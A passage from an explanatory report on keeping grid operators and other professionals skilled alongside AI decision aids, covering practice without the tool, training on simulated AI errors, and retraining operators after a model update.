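Their invented example is a company that plans heating and ventilation systems. If AI analysed all the data about a building, staff would no longer learn enough to check the resulting requirements or to plan the system well. In the final design, people analyse the data without AI and then propose possible systems, and the AI gives evidence for and against each. This protects their knowledge. But the company had wanted AI partly because its staff could not use the large volume of information from earlier projects, and the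 new design leaves much of that problem unsolved.

The same method could help a grid company decide what to automate. Software could collect forecasts and calculate flows, while the operator proposes the first remedy and the software tests it. She would then keep practising the search for solutions, which a tool that supplies all the options does not require. Because the published example is fictional, it can't show that such a role prevents skill loss or improves decisions. Operators may also resent doing by hand what they know the software can do faster, even if it helps their skills.

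### Regular practice without the tool

Employers can also set aside cases or shifts for work without AI advice. In the earlier example, software took over 90 of 100 congestion problems and left each of five operators with two a year. Suppose they now work out their own plan in 30 of the easy cases before they look at the tool's. Each then gets

30 ÷ 5 + 2 = 8 cases a year,

which is four times as much practice. Opening the tool's plans afterwards gives them feedback, and the grid is never without the software's help.

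This works when there is time to solve a problem twice. An air traffic controller would need a simulator, or a quiet period when she could safely work without the aid. But quiet periods provide mostly easy cases, so they could make her feel well practised without preparing her for dense traffic.

The study of airline pilots suggests that grid operators should practise diagnosing problems, predicting flows and choosing remedies themselves, because the pilots' manual control had held up better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Operators gain little from carrying out switching steps that someone else has chosen. The study did not test whether regular practice prevents the loss of these thinking skills, and it is unclear how many cases a year an operator would need. Testing operators without the tool, as described earlier, would show whether they had practised enough.

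AI could also make it easier to practise in a simulator. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes an assistant that operates several simulation programs for the user. It raises the possibility that trainees could explore the grid without first learning each program, which might help where experienced operators have little time to teach. The value of this practice would depend largely on whether trainees decide for themselves which line to disconnect and predict the result. If they ask the assistant to find and fix the congestion, they mainly learn to write requests.

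### Training with an AI that fails

Simulators can show operators failures they would rarely see at work. At the rate given earlier, one serious error in 500 recommendations, an operator who gets 200 recommendations a year would need more than 12 years, on average, to see five serious errors. An instructor could include five in a set of 20 simulated cases and discuss them the same afternoon.

Failures simulated in training should resemble those of the real tool. For GridOptions, they could include a day when only redispatch would work, or a forecast that leaves out a late change to maintenance. For a system with live data, the measurements could freeze while the advice still looked plausible. Switching the software off would teach operators to work without it, but not to recognise when it is wrong.

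This training can also lead operators to overestimate how often the AI fails, because it fails in a quarter of the training cases but in only 0.2% of real ones. Instructors should tell operators the real rate and include cases in which strange-looking advice is correct. Suppose an operator rejected one of the five bad plans and one of the 15 good ones before training, and four bad ones and six good ones afterward. She now catches more errors, but partly because she rejects more plans of both kinds. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the unnecessary rejections do.

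The Marvin game suggests people can learn an AI's weaknesses from its errors if the pattern is simple and they get feedback. An experienced operator might learn faster than the players because she can see why a plan is bad, or she might reject the plan without learning anything general about the tool. Instructors could check what she learned by giving her new cases a month later and asking her to predict where the tool will fail before showing her its advice. Training on the tool's errors covers only failures someone has already thought of, so it can't replace checks on ordinary advice.

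### Retraining after an update

The second Marvin experiment showed that an update can make this knowledge obsolete even if it improves accuracy. Telling operators that accuracy has risen from 95% to 98% would not help them find the new errors and might discourage them from checking.

Developers can look for such changes by running both versions on the same past cases and sorting them into cases both get right, cases both get wrong, old errors the update fixed, and new errors it introduced. Retraining should start with the new errors, because operators' existing habits will lead them to accept those. It should also cover the fixed errors, since operators who don't know about the fixes will keep checking for faults that no longer occur.

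A small set of cases can miss a new weakness. If the weakness affects one case in 100, a random set of 100 cases has a 63% chance of including an affected case, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. Developers who know what they changed can improve these odds by choosing cases the change is likely to affect. For example, if a new version of GridOptions covered more substations, they could choose days when switching at the added substations affects the old area.

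For air traffic agents, the exams that Carvell and colleagues describe could serve the same purpose. Instructors assessed Hawk again after its developers changed its rules, and controllers could learn from a short summary of the differences which of their old expectations to drop. The Marvin experiment measured the harm from an incompatible update but did not test whether retraining reduces it. Before a new version goes live, a control room could ask operators to predict its output in 20 or 30 cases, and delay the change if they still predict the old version's output.
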